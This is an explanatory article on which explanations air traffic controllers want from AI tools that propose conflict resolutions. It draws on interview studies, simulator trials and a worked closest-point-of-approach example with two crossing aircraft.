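# What explanations air traffic controllers need from AI that advises on conflict resolution

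## Conflict resolution, advisories and explanations

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart by giving instructions to their pilots, mostly by radio. Between the climb from one airport and the descent towards another, a flight crosses a series of sectors, blocks of airspace that each have their own controllers. In a *conflict*, two aircraft are predicted to come closer than the *separation minimum*, the smallest distance that the rules allow between them. En route, that is commonly 5 nautical miles (NM; one is 1.85 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either distance is enough, so two airliners may pass over the same point at the same time if one is 1,000 feet higher. Conflict resolution means changing the path of one or both aircraft early enough to keep at least one of those distances.

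Several research groups have built software that works out such a change and proposes it to the controller as an *advisory*, which the controller may accept, modify or reject. Most designers have assumed that an advisory should come with reasons, as Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (an ATCO is an air traffic control officer). Whether controllers want those reasons, and when, depends a good deal on how they work.

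### From radar screen to instruction

Two controllers usually share a busy sector. The planner looks at incoming traffic and agrees with neighbouring sectors on the level at which each flight will cross the border. The executive watches the radar screen, speaks to the pilots and resolves the conflicts that remain. When traffic is low, such as at night, one person may take both roles. Böhm, Meier and colleagues call this single-controller operation in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*.

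On the radar screen, each aircraft is a moving symbol with a label that gives its call sign, level and speed. The executive controller looks for pairs of aircraft on converging paths that share a level, or will share one during a climb or descent, then estimates which will reach the crossing point first and by how much. SESAR JU's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), the modernisation plan of the European partnership for research on air traffic management (ATM), lists three software functions that help with this in a typical control centre: conflict detection, assistance with resolution, and "what-if" probing, in which the controller tries out a change on the screen before giving it to a pilot. The plan puts the short-term conflict alert, an alarm for conflicts that planning has missed, in a separate group called safety nets.

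The executive has a few ways to resolve a conflict. A change of level gives a clear-cut result if no other traffic occupies the new level. A turn, which controllers call a vector, works at any level but lengthens the flight, and someone has to remember to send the aircraft back to its route. A change of speed disturbs the flight least but acts slowly. The executive can also send an aircraft direct to a later point on its route, which sometimes removes the crossing.

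All of this happens within minutes. A conflict-resolution prototype from the European research project TAPAS had a look-ahead time of 10 minutes (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022, *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*). One of the eight controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed wanted any explanation available at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. The same executive controller may have a dozen other flights to watch in that time.

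### Two aircraft at one level

Suppose two aircraft, A and B, fly at the same level on routes that cross at right angles. A is 48 NM west of the crossing point and flies east at 480 knots (NM per hour). B is 48 NM south of it and flies north at 450 knots. With the crossing point as the origin, A is at (−48, 0) and B is at (0, −48).

Let **r** be B's position minus A's, and **v** B's velocity minus A's. If both fly straight on, the distance between them after a time t is the length of **r** + **v**t. The square of that length is |**r**|² + 2(**r**·**v**)t + |**v**|²t², which is smallest where its derivative with respect to t is zero. That moment is the *closest point of approach* (CPA):

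t = −**r**·**v** / |**v**|²

distance at CPA = |**r** × **v**| / |**v**|

In two dimensions, **r**·**v** is rₓvₓ + r_y v_y, and **r** × **v** is rₓv_y − r_y vₓ. A negative t means the aircraft are already moving apart.

A flies at 8 NM per minute and B at 7.5. So **r** = (48, −48) and **v** = (−8, 7.5), which gives **r**·**v** = −744 and |**v**|² = 120.25. The aircraft reach the CPA after 744 / 120.25 = 6.2 minutes. The cross product is −24 and |**v**| is 10.97, so they pass 24 / 10.97 = 2.2 NM apart, less than half the minimum. They first come within 5 NM of each other after about 5.8 minutes, which is the controller's deadline.

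A reaches the crossing point 24 seconds ahead of B. Turning B to the left, towards the west, therefore takes it further behind A.

| Immediate instruction to B | Distance at CPA | Time to CPA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 NM | 6.2 min |
| Left 5 degrees | 5.0 NM (4.96, just under the minimum) | 5.9 min |
| Left 10 degrees | 7.7 NM | 5.7 min |
| Left 15 degrees | 10.5 NM | 5.5 min |
| Right 5 degrees | 0.6 NM | 6.5 min |

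The 5-degree right turn in the last row makes the conflict worse, because it cancels A's small lead and brings the two aircraft almost together. B would have to turn about 15 degrees to pass safely in front of A, and the separation would still be only 6.0 NM. Changing speed has little effect at this range. If B slows by 7 knots, the distance at CPA grows from 2.2 to 2.7 NM, and B would have to slow by about 36 knots to reach 5 NM. A climb or descent of 1,000 feet also works if B completes it within the 5.8 minutes.

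Each minute that the controller waits before giving the 10-degree left turn also reduces the distance at CPA by 0.9 NM, so after three minutes the same instruction yields barely 5.0 NM. These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the turn as instantaneous, whereas a pilot must first hear the instruction and read it back. With that delay included, the 5-degree turn, which already falls short of the required separation, would fall further short.

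### What an advisory tool adds

A detection tool would show the executive controller that aircraft A and B will pass 2.2 NM apart in 6.2 minutes. An advisory tool would also propose a resolution, such as "B, left 10 degrees".

Valle and colleagues describe a fairly complete example, the TAPAS prototype. Its software received radar tracks and flight plans every 30 seconds and projected each flight forward, along its plan if the aircraft was following it and along its actual course otherwise. One component then chose among changes of level, course changes of 10 or 20 degrees, speed changes of 7 knots and direct routings. It had been trained by reinforcement learning on a year of Spanish en-route traffic, including the instructions controllers had given. The controller saw a table listing the aircraft in conflict, their altitudes, the conflict's predicted start and end times, the time of the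 CPA and a severity score. A second table ranked the possible instructions by their likelihood of resolving the conflict. Another component checked whether each aircraft then flew as the software had planned.

How much the controller still decides depends on the level of automation. SESAR JU's *A.3. Automation roadmap*, part of the 2025 Master Plan, describes four levels by the human's role. The right-hand column below applies them to A and B.

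| Level | Human role | With A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | The display marks which headings keep the two apart; the controller picks one. |
| 2 | Director | The software proposes 10 degrees left for B; the controller accepts, improves or rejects it. |
| 3 | Supervisor | The controller has assigned B to the software, which issues the turn; the controller can override it. |
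| 4 | Safeguarder | The software runs the traffic and proposes a return to a lower level when it nears the limits of its design. |

An advisory in the sense used so far belongs to level 2, where the need for an explanation is easiest to state because the controller must judge a single proposal. At level 1, the display of safe headings already shows much of the reason. At level 3, the controller must decide when to intervene, and so needs to see problems developing in traffic that another person or system is handling.

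The same level number means different things on different automation scales. Valle and colleagues used the 2020 edition of the Master Plan, in which the human initiates every action at levels 1 and 2 and monitors the system at level 3. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own AI levels. Its Level 1 is assistance to a human, and its Level 2 is cooperation or collaboration between human and AI. Level 3, which EASA (2026) addressed in a draft for consultation, is "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent.

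Some projects limit automation to certain tasks. CODA, a European project on digital assistants for en-route controllers, has a mode that only informs, one that recommends and waits for confirmation, and one that starts an action unless the controller vetoes it. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) confine all three modes to non-critical support tasks and leave separation and conflict resolution to the human in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. Their findings about delegation therefore apply only indirectly to a tool that proposes headings to resolve conflicts.

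### Explanation and transparency

Experimenters call a screen that shows only "B, left 10 degrees" a *black-box display*, and they usually compare explanations against it. A designer might add more detail about how the system reached its advice, such as the projected tracks, the severity score and the ranked list of alternatives. Or the designer might add a reason for the advice, such as that a 10-degree turn gives 7.7 NM of separation, while a 5-degree turn would leave the aircraft slightly closer than the minimum. Researchers use the terms *transparency* and *explainability* for these additions, but they don't agree on which term refers to which.

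Fennedy and colleagues associate transparency with what the system is doing and how it works, and explainability with why it did one thing and not another. In their account, a system can have either without the other. A conflict detector that revealed its whole neural network would be transparent but explain nothing to a controller. A message that two flight paths converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes explains the alert even if the manufacturer keeps the algorithm secret.

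In TAPAS the order is nearly reversed. Valle and colleagues treat explainability as information about the inner mechanisms of the model, including why it chose one decision over others. They treat transparency as the further step of putting such explanations into a form that people with different expertise can understand. The conflict-resolution prototype had no separate explanation component. It displayed the facts of the conflict and the ranked instructions, and the project counted that as transparency.

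Project Bluebird, a British programme that develops computer agents for air traffic control, calls an agent transparent if it supports both explainability, which concerns how it decides, and interpretability, which concerns why (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*). The team showed controllers the agent's plan for an aircraft and the *relevant aircraft*, meaning the other traffic that limits what that aircraft can safely do. If a third aircraft, C, were flying just west of B's route, C would be relevant to B and might be the reason for proposing 10 degrees instead of 15.

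The differences matter when comparing results. A trial that finds no benefit from "transparency" may have tested a chart of safe headings, a list of parameters or a written reason, and a null result for one of these is weak evidence about the others. Here, *transparency* means how far a system shows its inputs, workings and intentions, whether or not the controller understands them. An *explanation* is information that lets the controller understand why the software gave this advisory or did not give another. This is closest to the usage of Fennedy and colleagues. Where a study uses the words differently, the content of its display determines which term applies here.

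A *contrastive* explanation answers the second kind of question, why the AI advised one action and not another. A controller who had meant to turn B to the right needs to know that a 5-degree right turn would bring B within 0.6 NM of A, not how the algorithm works.

EASA also distinguishes explanations by audience. Its definition of explainability, which Fennedy and colleagues quote, requires understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. *Operational explainability* is for end users, here the controller, and *development explainability* is for the people who design and audit the system. If the system advises turning B left, an auditor might want to know whether a model trained on one region's traffic has learned patterns that fail in another. The answer is important for the audit but doesn't help a controller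 who has less than six minutes to separate two aircraft. Timing matters because even a correct explanation, if it arrives late or takes too long to read, leaves the controller less distance in which to separate them.

### In service and in simulation in late 2026

Tools for conflict detection and what-if probing are established in many control centres. It is harder to say how many centres have conventional software that also proposes resolutions. SESAR JU lists resolution assistance among the functions of a typical centre, but it calls its examples indicative and does not count installations. In its roadmap, SESAR JU expects European air traffic management to be at automation level 0 in 2030, a step below the "enhanced decision-maker". It expects level 2 by 2035, and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045.

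The AI tools whose explanations researchers have studied with controllers are further from service. TAPAS ran its conflict-resolution trials over three days in a simulator, with Spanish controllers working as executive controllers without a planner. In Bluebird, controllers watched agents run a simulated sector and commented on what they saw. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes the project's core goal as an environment for training and testing such agents, built around a digital replica of British en-route airspace. CODA has reached the prototype stage. None of these projects reports a controller using its advisories to separate real aircraft, so the evidence on explanations comes from people who knew no passengers were at risk.

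The United States uses an AI system in its airspace that news coverage has often described as AI for air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) around Washington on 21 September 2026. It extended the system to all 22 American en-route centres on 10 November, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. SMART combines some 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion and suggest other routes and schedules. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the FAA wants it to plan hours, days and even weeks ahead, and that it is meant to cut delays, not to improve safety.

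SMART's users are traffic managers, who look after flows of flights across the whole airspace. A recommendation goes from FAA specialists in Washington to the national command centre in Virginia, and then to the managers of a local facility, who decide whether to act on it. Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence built the software, said in an interview for KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that controllers remain in charge of keeping aircraft separated. SMART may well need to explain its recommendations, and more than two dozen members of Congress have asked about its testing and training. But several people can study and question a rerouting proposal made hours ahead. The executive dealing with A and B cannot do this with a heading, so experience with SMART will reveal little about how to explain one. Flights across the country stopped three days after the national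 rollout, but this is not evidence about AI in conflict resolution either. Officials blamed communications failures and said SMART had no part in them, iAfrica reported.

The German trials come much closer to the controller's own work. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC) in a four-year project called LOKI, in response to a shortage of staff. Böhm and colleagues report that in earlier simulations, one controller with a set of assistance tools had handled up to 80% of a sector's declared capacity, but the number of new tools added to the workload. DLR therefore designed DIRC to instruct some aircraft directly while the human guides the rest and oversees the whole sector. Bruder (2024), who led the project's research, lists controller workshops in 2022, 2023 and 2024 among the steps in DIRC's design.

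DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations with DIRC, human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. A second announcement, *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*, adds that European controllers took part and handled this load safely and efficiently. Neither gives the number of controllers, their workload or the losses of separation. The 25% figure is promising, but it comes from the developer and measures the team's capacity, not whether the human understood what DIRC was doing.

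The interface work gets nearer to that. Böhm and colleagues tested two designs with four controllers and six other experts, using still images of a conflict, an emergency and a request for a direct route. One design resembled the flight strips controllers use for notes about each aircraft. The other was a separate display that repeated the radar picture and described the problem and the planned action in a short text. Participants rated the separate display higher, at 6.6 out of 10 against 5.5, and looked back and forth between screens less often when using it. With either design, they took about 19 seconds on average to deal with an event. For A and B, that delay would reduce the effect of the 10-degree turn by about 0.3 NM. A test with ten people and no moving traffic can only indicate tendencies. Participants liked the idea of giving DIRC all flights above a fixed level of about 36,500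 feet, but thought the rigid boundary was a hindrance when something urgent happened. In complex situations, the controllers did not expect DIRC to find a solution and preferred to guide the aircraft themselves.

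## Finding out which tasks call for an explanation

Comparing two finished displays, as DLR did for DIRC, shows which one controllers prefer, but not whether or when their work calls for an explanation. Teams that don't find this out first can end up explaining the wrong thing. In ARTIMATION, a European project on transparent automation, controllers saw charts of the factors behind a predicted take-off delay. Fennedy and colleagues report that all three versions drew criticism because the chosen factors had little operational relevance, however clearly the charts presented them.

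Fennedy and colleagues asked controllers about their needs before designing any display. Their study is small, but it is the most direct attempt so far to find out which of a controller's tasks require an explanation from a conflict-resolution tool.

### Where the eleven goals come from

The list of tasks came from outside aviation. *EUCA* (End-User-Centered explainable AI; Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework for designing explanations for people with no technical knowledge of AI. The framework starts from the *explanation goal*, the reason someone looks at an explanation, such as a surprising prediction or a report to write. It includes eleven such goals, collected from earlier literature.

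They then interviewed 32 members of the public around Vancouver in 2019, for 67 minutes each on average. Participants imagined using AI to price a house, estimate their risk of diabetes, judge a self-driving car or prepare for an exam on birds. In the first round, the researchers described a goal and asked whether the person would accept the AI's help, whether they would need an explanation, and what it should contain. In the second round, participants saw cards with twelve forms of explanation, including a bar chart of influential factors, a similar case and a written rule. They picked, ranked, altered and combined the cards for each goal. Holding the cards back until the second round was sensible, since seeing them earlier could well have influenced what participants asked for.

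Jin and colleagues matched goals to tasks, so learning from the AI came up only in the bird task and safety only in the car task. Fennedy and colleagues kept all eleven goals and rewrote each for air traffic control, which changed the meaning of some. "Improving the predicted outcome" had meant lowering one's risk of diabetes or raising the price of a house, but now meant modifying an advisory to suit the traffic flow. "Detecting bias" had mostly meant checking whether the AI worked equally well for people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, but now meant noticing that it dealt with higher aircraft before equally urgent lower ones. These changes make the two studies less comparable than they seem from their shared labels.

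### Eight controllers and one imagined advisory

Fennedy and colleagues recruited eight licensed controllers online, from four nations on three continents. They were 31 to 48 years old and had an average of 7.8 years of experience. Three also worked as instructors. Each controller took part by video call for 2 to 3.5 hours, using a virtual whiteboard for cards and sketches. The researchers first interviewed them about AI and about explanations in training, then presented a scenario in which a controller is managing a busy sector at peak traffic and an AI system has detected a conflict. The system proposes turning one aircraft and changing the level of another.

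The researchers repeated this scenario before every goal and gave each controller the goals in a different random order. For each goal, they asked controllers whether they would accept the AI as decision support and which explanation, if any, they would need.

The table lists the goals roughly in order of demand. For safety and bias, Fennedy and colleagues describe a strong need but don't give the count in their text.

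| Goal | What the controller imagined | Wanted an explanation | Reception of the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate reports | Documenting an action and its rationale | 8 of 8 | Mostly "not applicable" |
| Communicate with stakeholders | Explaining to a supervisor why the advisory is the safest option | 7 of 8 | Mostly "not applicable" |
| Learn from AI | Using the advisory to understand complex traffic and new strategies | 6 of 8 | 5 accepted, 2 hesitated, 1 rejected |
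| Differentiate similar instances | Asking why two similar conflicts drew different advisories | 6 of 8 | Mixed |
| Ensure safety | Checking that the resolution is safe (CPA, safety margin) | Strong need, count not stated | Mostly rejected |
| Detect bias | Noticing that higher aircraft get priority over equally urgent lower ones | Strong need, count not stated | Mostly rejected |
| Resolve disagreement | Believing that a direct vector would be enough | Half | Rejected more often than accepted |
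| Improve predictions | Modifying the advisory slightly to fit the traffic flow | Half | Not stated |
| Balance multiple objectives | Wondering whether the advisory disrupts another sector | Half | Accepted more often than rejected; 3 said it depended |
| Calibrate trust | Doubting the advisory for lack of experience with the system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on demand | Mostly rejected |
| Align with AI | Finding that the advisory matches one's own assessment | 1 of 8, on demand only | 8 of 8 accepted |

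The largest difference was between writing a report, where everyone wanted an explanation, and agreeing with the AI, where almost nobody did. Jin and colleagues had found something similar with laypeople. When the prediction matched their expectations, some participants accepted it without looking further, and one said they would "not even waste my time" on an explanation. The agreement between two such different groups is mildly encouraging, although both answered questions based on the same list of goals.

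When the AI disagreed with them, most of the laypeople wanted to know why, compared with half of the controllers. This may be because a controller usually has a workable solution already and only minutes to use it, while someone selling a house is not an expert and has no such deadline.

Whether controllers rejected the advisory is a poor guide to whether they wanted an explanation. Most rejected it when they doubted its safety, suspected bias, or did not trust the system. They asked for explanations when the concern was safety or bias, but mostly declined them when they distrusted the system. An explanation can address a doubt about safety with a distance in nautical miles, but a controller who doubts the whole system will also doubt the reasons it gives. The laypeople in Jin's study who had this kind of doubt asked above all for evidence of how well the AI had performed. For a new advisory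 tool, a record of past results may reduce distrust more than a reason for each heading.

Some of the noes in the table also mean "not now". For learning and for similar conflicts, the two controllers counted as noes still saw a use for explanations, but mainly after live operations. When trust is low, only one controller wanted an explanation, or three if requests for an explanation on demand are included. The difference matters a lot to a designer, because an explanation that appears automatically takes up space and attention with every advisory, while a button takes up very little until someone presses it.

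### High demand, low rank

At the end of each session, the controllers sorted the eleven goals, either into categories of their own or by importance to them as controllers, with ties allowed. Ensuring safety ranked highest, with a median rank of 1.5. Writing reports and communicating with a supervisor ranked lowest, with medians of 9.25 and 9.5. These were also the two tasks for which the most controllers wanted an explanation.

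The demand figure reflects how much a task depends on an explanation, while the rank reflects how much the task matters to someone whose main job is to keep aircraft apart, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Controllers have to give reasons when they document a decision, but they write the report long after the aircraft have passed each other. One participant considered such goals "more suited for managers", and another said that they did not directly affect the quality of live control.

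For a live display, safety seems a better starting point than reporting. Reporting had the highest demand, but safety ranked first and controllers also expressed a strong need for explanations there. A safety explanation can be short. For aircraft A and B in the earlier example, "7.7 NM at CPA" already provides much of the information needed for the safety goal. The same figure, stored with the time and the traffic picture, could later go into a report, so a team may be able to serve both purposes.

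How far can one rely on the ranking? Fennedy and colleagues applied a Friedman test, which checks whether people who rank the same items agree more than they would by chance. It adds up the ranks that each goal received. If controllers ranked at random, each goal would average about 6, the middle of 1 to 11. The test statistic grows as the totals move apart. Leaving aside a correction for ties, it is:

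χ² = [12 / (N·k·(k + 1))] · ΣRⱼ² − 3N(k + 1)

N is the number of controllers, k is the number of goals, and Rⱼ is the sum of the ranks for goal j. With N = 8 and k = 11, the result was 16.05 (p = .098). Random rankings would produce a spread at least this large about one time in ten, so the differences are not significant at the usual threshold of .05.

Dividing 16.05 by its largest possible value, N(k − 1) = 80, gives Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Here W is 0.20, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.09 between pairs of controllers' rankings. A designer who knew how one controller ranked the goals could therefore predict almost nothing about how another would rank them.

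Controllers may still care more about safety than about reports, because a test with only eight people can easily miss a real difference. This test also covers all eleven goals at once, so it can miss a difference between the highest- and lowest-rated goals. The medians are a plausible hint about those extremes, but they aren't enough to decide whether, for example, learning from the AI deserves more effort than handling disagreement.

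### What eight interviews can support

The counts have similar limits. Even if the eight controllers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for "8 of 8" would run from 63% to 100% of all controllers, and the interval for "4 of 8" from 16% to 84%. A difference of one or two controllers between goals therefore means little.

The contrast between reports and agreement is more robust. Seven controllers wanted an explanation for reports but not for agreement, and none wanted the reverse. If both directions were equally likely, a split this one-sided would occur about 1.6% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the finding, because this is the most striking of the 55 pairs that the eleven goals form.

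The controllers also held different ratings, the parts of a licence that permit particular kinds of work. Only three of the eight were rated for area control, which covers en-route traffic. The other five were rated for approach control, which handles arrivals and departures around airports, and two of them were also rated for the control tower. Three controllers therefore had experience directly relevant to an en-route tool, but their answers cannot be identified from the totals.

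The wording of the goals is a more serious problem. The controller who "generates reports" must document an action "and its rationale", and the one who communicates with a supervisor must "explain why it is the safest option". It would be odd to accept either task and then decline an explanation. The agreement goal makes an explanation seem less necessary, because it tells the controller that the advisory already matches their assessment. These phrases may explain part of the spread between 8 of 8 and 1 of 8. The report figure also mixes two needs. Controllers asked partly for help with paperwork, such as automatic transcription, which would be useful even if the AI gave no reason for its advice.

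The controllers in the study didn't use the tool, either. They heard about an advisory with no traffic to manage and no time pressure, so they could ask for explanations without having to weigh the time that reading them takes away from other aircraft. Fennedy and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which controllers preferred the black-box display to the versions with explanations, and they call for objective measures in future work. Controllers may also want some explanations they didn't ask for, because they can hardly predict which of a system's mistakes they will want explained if they have never seen it make any.

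### Other ways to establish the need

Project Bluebird's sessions avoid the last problem because controllers there commented on working agents. Procter and colleagues showed them two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules and plans no further than its next instruction, while Falcon optimises plans for all aircraft together. The controllers questioned why Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant when the catch-up speed was only 12 knots. They were also baffled that Hawk kept vectoring a flight that could have resumed its own navigation.

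Their second question concerns an instruction the agent failed to give. Controllers interviewed about one proposed resolution are unlikely to raise such a question, because there is no advisory to ask about. The study also showed how controllers' opinions develop as they watch an agent over time. One controller described growing more negative as an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. But Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and do not report how many controllers took part. The controllers were also observing, so they had more time to wonder about a decision than they would have had while running the sector.

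Researchers can begin even earlier, by studying the work as it is now. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports an ethnographic study of British controllers and instructors, based on their everyday experience and ideas of trust. It concludes that controllers will need training in the strengths and weaknesses of AI agents, and explanations that connect an agent's behaviour to its circumstances. Such fieldwork can reveal needs that no one thought to list, but it is less help to a designer deciding what to show on screen beside a particular advisory.

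The closest later study of controllers' needs is the CODA work published in 2026. Veyrié and colleagues used structured workshops with expert controllers to work out what their assistant may take over, when it should hand tasks over, how far ahead it should show its intentions and how selective its explanations should be. Their assistant leaves conflict resolution to the human, so the results can neither confirm nor contradict the eleven-goal study. No one appears to have replicated that study with other controllers.

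Literature reviews take fewer resources than any of these methods. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*, examined 236 articles and reviewed 48 in depth, in preparation for an AI pilot and an AI co-controller at DLR. They define an information need as the gap between what people know and what they must know to reach a goal. They found the same divide between developers and end users that EASA draws. They also note that some needs are more urgent than others, which a yes-or-no question such as "do you need an explanation?" doesn't capture. They offer their findings as input for studies of particular applications, which seems right, because a review can suggest that controllers will want to know a tool's limitations but not whether they will want this while they are resolving a conflict.

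Other designers begin with theories of reasoning. In a framework that Wang and colleagues published in 2019, summarised by Fennedy and colleagues, a team first identifies users' reasoning goals and likely biases, from the literature or by working with users. The team then selects explanations that support those goals or counter those biases, and builds them into the interface. Jin and colleagues consider the framework too abstract to guide the design of a specific tool. But it has a clear advantage over interviews, because people rarely report their own biases. For example, a controller who has decided to turn aircraft B to the right may look mainly for evidence that the turn will work, and is unlikely to give that habit as a reason for needing an explanation.

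One tool for controllers already draws on *construal level theory*, a psychological theory about how abstractly or concretely people think. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* describes an assistant that suggests the order of arrivals and departures at single-runway airports. The assistant gives a written explanation for every change of sequence, in layers of detail that the controller can open one at a time. The layers come from the theory, but the designers had to decide how they should look. A team would still have to find out from controllers which changes need explaining.

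### Repeating the exercise

A team with its own advisory tool could repeat the study in a few weeks and avoid several of its weaknesses. The steps below combine Fennedy and colleagues' procedure with EUCA's prototyping method and the observation used in Bluebird.

1. Follow the work before writing any questions. Sit with controllers in the sectors where the tool will run, and note what they ask each other about a resolution, during the shift and after it. Add these questions to the eleven goals and drop the goals that never arise.

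2. Recruit controllers with the right rating, and include people who read explanations later, such as supervisors and incident investigators. To estimate a proportion near one half to within 20 percentage points, a team needs about 24 people. With eight, it should treat the counts as leads to follow up.

3. Turn each goal into a specific traffic situation with positions, speeds and an advisory. Take words like "explain" and "rationale" out of the description, so that the request for reasons has to come from the controller. Try the material on a few people first. Jin and colleagues revised some of their cards after five interviews.

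4. Before showing any design, ask what the controller would do with the advisory, what they would want to know, and when. Record "at once", "on demand", "after the shift" and "never" as separate answers. Vary the order of the situations. Have two people code the transcripts independently and compare the results, because categories that seem obvious often are not. In the EUCA study, the coders' agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.43 at first and rose to 0.88 after they had clarified their definitions.

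5. Ask for two rankings, one of how important each task is and one of how much an explanation would help with it. This separates the two things that diverged for reports. Publish every controller's ranking along with the medians, so that others can see how far they agree.

6. Bring out rough paper cards with possible explanations, and let controllers choose, combine and redraw them on a still picture of the traffic. Then change the facts on the cards and ask again. Jin and colleagues noticed that a few participants had picked a card for the particular facts printed on it, regardless of its form.

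7. Put the most promising explanations behind a button in a simulator with moving traffic. Count how often controllers press it in each situation, how long they look, and what they do next. If those who asked for an explanation in the interview never open it under load, move it to the replay or the report before spending more effort on its design.

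## When controllers accept or reject an advisory without an explanation

The controllers in the eleven-goal interviews saw little need for an explanation when the advisory matched their own assessment, and some saw no point in one after deciding against an advisory. If controllers behave this way at work, how well an advisory fits their own plan may matter more than the reasons given for it. Two European projects, MUFASA and MAHALO, tested this by varying how closely their advisories resembled what each controller would have done.

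### Reasons for not wanting a reason

A controller who agrees with an advisory has already done the reasoning. One participant told Fennedy and colleagues that they "had already formed an impression of the explanation". Suppose the executive controller has decided to turn aircraft B 10 degrees left, and the software then proposes the same turn. A message that B will pass behind aircraft A at 7.7 NM would only repeat what the controller has worked out. The one participant who still wanted the option of an explanation said that some conflicts leave time to read it.

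Controllers who decide against an advisory have other reasons to skip the explanation, including the time it takes to read. One participant mostly didn't need an explanation for an advisory they were rejecting. Another, who imagined modifying the advisory, said they could already see the problem, since they were improving on the solution.

Participants' reasons for rejecting the advisory included trust in their own skills, doubt that the solution was the best one, and the length of the radio transmission. The imagined advisory required two instructions and two readbacks, while a single vector would need only one of each, and an explanation can't shorten the radio calls.

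One participant wanted a reason when they disagreed with an advisory, and thought it could completely change their decision. Those who saw no use for a reason seem to have been describing the moment after they had made up their minds. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on MAHALO and ARTIMATION, therefore recommends giving controllers an advisory before they have decided what to do. It reports that controllers had rejected some valid solutions simply because these did not match their own strategy. However, a controller who receives an advisory before forming a plan has nothing to compare it with.

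Five of the eight controllers also thought an explanation was unnecessary because they distrusted the whole system, and one participant called distrust a bias in itself. Another suspected that they would need a more detailed explanation to be convinced, and a third wanted explanations to become comfortable with the system. The interviews can't show whether explanations would have changed that distrust.

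### The theory of strategic conformance

Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn proposed another way to win acceptance, by changing the advice instead of arguing for it. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines the term as the degree to which a decision aid's apparent problem-solving style matches the user's. Style includes both the solution and the apparent reasoning behind it. Only the appearance matters, so software can conform even if no human could follow its calculations, as long as it turns aircraft B behind aircraft A when the controller would have done so.

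The theory responds to a series of conflict-resolution tools that controllers did not adopt. Many of these tools searched for a mathematical optimum, such as the shortest route, while controllers rely on rules of thumb, such as putting two aircraft on diverging courses. According to Westin, a tool brings benefits only if controllers use it, but they may not use it until they have seen the benefits. His model distinguishes a fairly stable inclination to use automation from trust in a particular system, which grows or shrinks with experience. Familiar solutions are meant to encourage controllers to use a tool in its first months, before they have had that experience.

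*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) argues that controllers expect standard flows and tidy headings, and that optimised trajectories often look erratic or robotic to them. It says this reduces trust and makes the manoeuvre harder to express in standard radio phrases. The phrasing problem is plausible, since a path with many small corrections can't be given in one short call like "left 10 degrees". But the claim about trust appears in a review of earlier methods, and it still needs to be tested in experiments like those in MUFASA and MAHALO.

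Conformance can help only if each controller solves similar conflicts in a similar way, because otherwise there is no style to match. Controllers must also differ from one another, or a single standard style would suit them all. Westin expects conformance to matter mainly to experts, who have settled strategies, and mainly while a tool is new. He doesn't claim that conformance produces better solutions.

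He also sees a drawback for teams, because the planner and the executive need to anticipate each other's decisions, and personalised software would preserve individual habits that their training evens out. One controller in the Fennedy study had the same concern, and saw no room for creativity in live traffic because it makes a colleague's work unpredictable. This controller preferred solutions that the rest of the team would readily accept.

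### Controllers who met their own solutions

MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) tested the theory by presenting controllers with human solutions disguised as automated advice. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland first resolved a series of conflicts by hand. The researchers spent the next two weeks turning these solutions into advisories, then invited the same controllers back to try the supposed automated aid. Half of the advisories replayed the controller's own solution to that conflict. The other half replayed the solution of a colleague who had resolved the same conflict safely but differently, for example by instructing the other aircraft or by changing speed instead of heading.

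The researchers rotated the traffic picture and renamed the entry and exit points to hide the repetition. Controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own work. Each advisory appeared on a *solution space diagram*, a ring drawn around the aircraft to mark the headings that would lead to a conflict. The controllers could see which turns were safe but got no reason for the one proposed. They had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory.

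| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement, standardised score | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

The differences in acceptance (p = .005), agreement (p = .001) and overall response time (p = .007) were all significant. Controllers accepted advisories in their own style about 18 percentage points more often with no added explanation, a substantial effect. The one second saved in response time matters less, because each second the controller spends considering the 10-degree turn for aircraft B reduces separation by only about 0.015 NM. Any real benefit would come from having more attention left for other traffic.

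Controllers took longest to reject a colleague's solution. Westin had expected them to reject the least familiar solutions fastest, because a large mismatch should be easy to spot. They may have looked for merit in the colleague's solution before turning it down. If so, a poorly matched advisory would take up a controller's time even when the controller never uses it.

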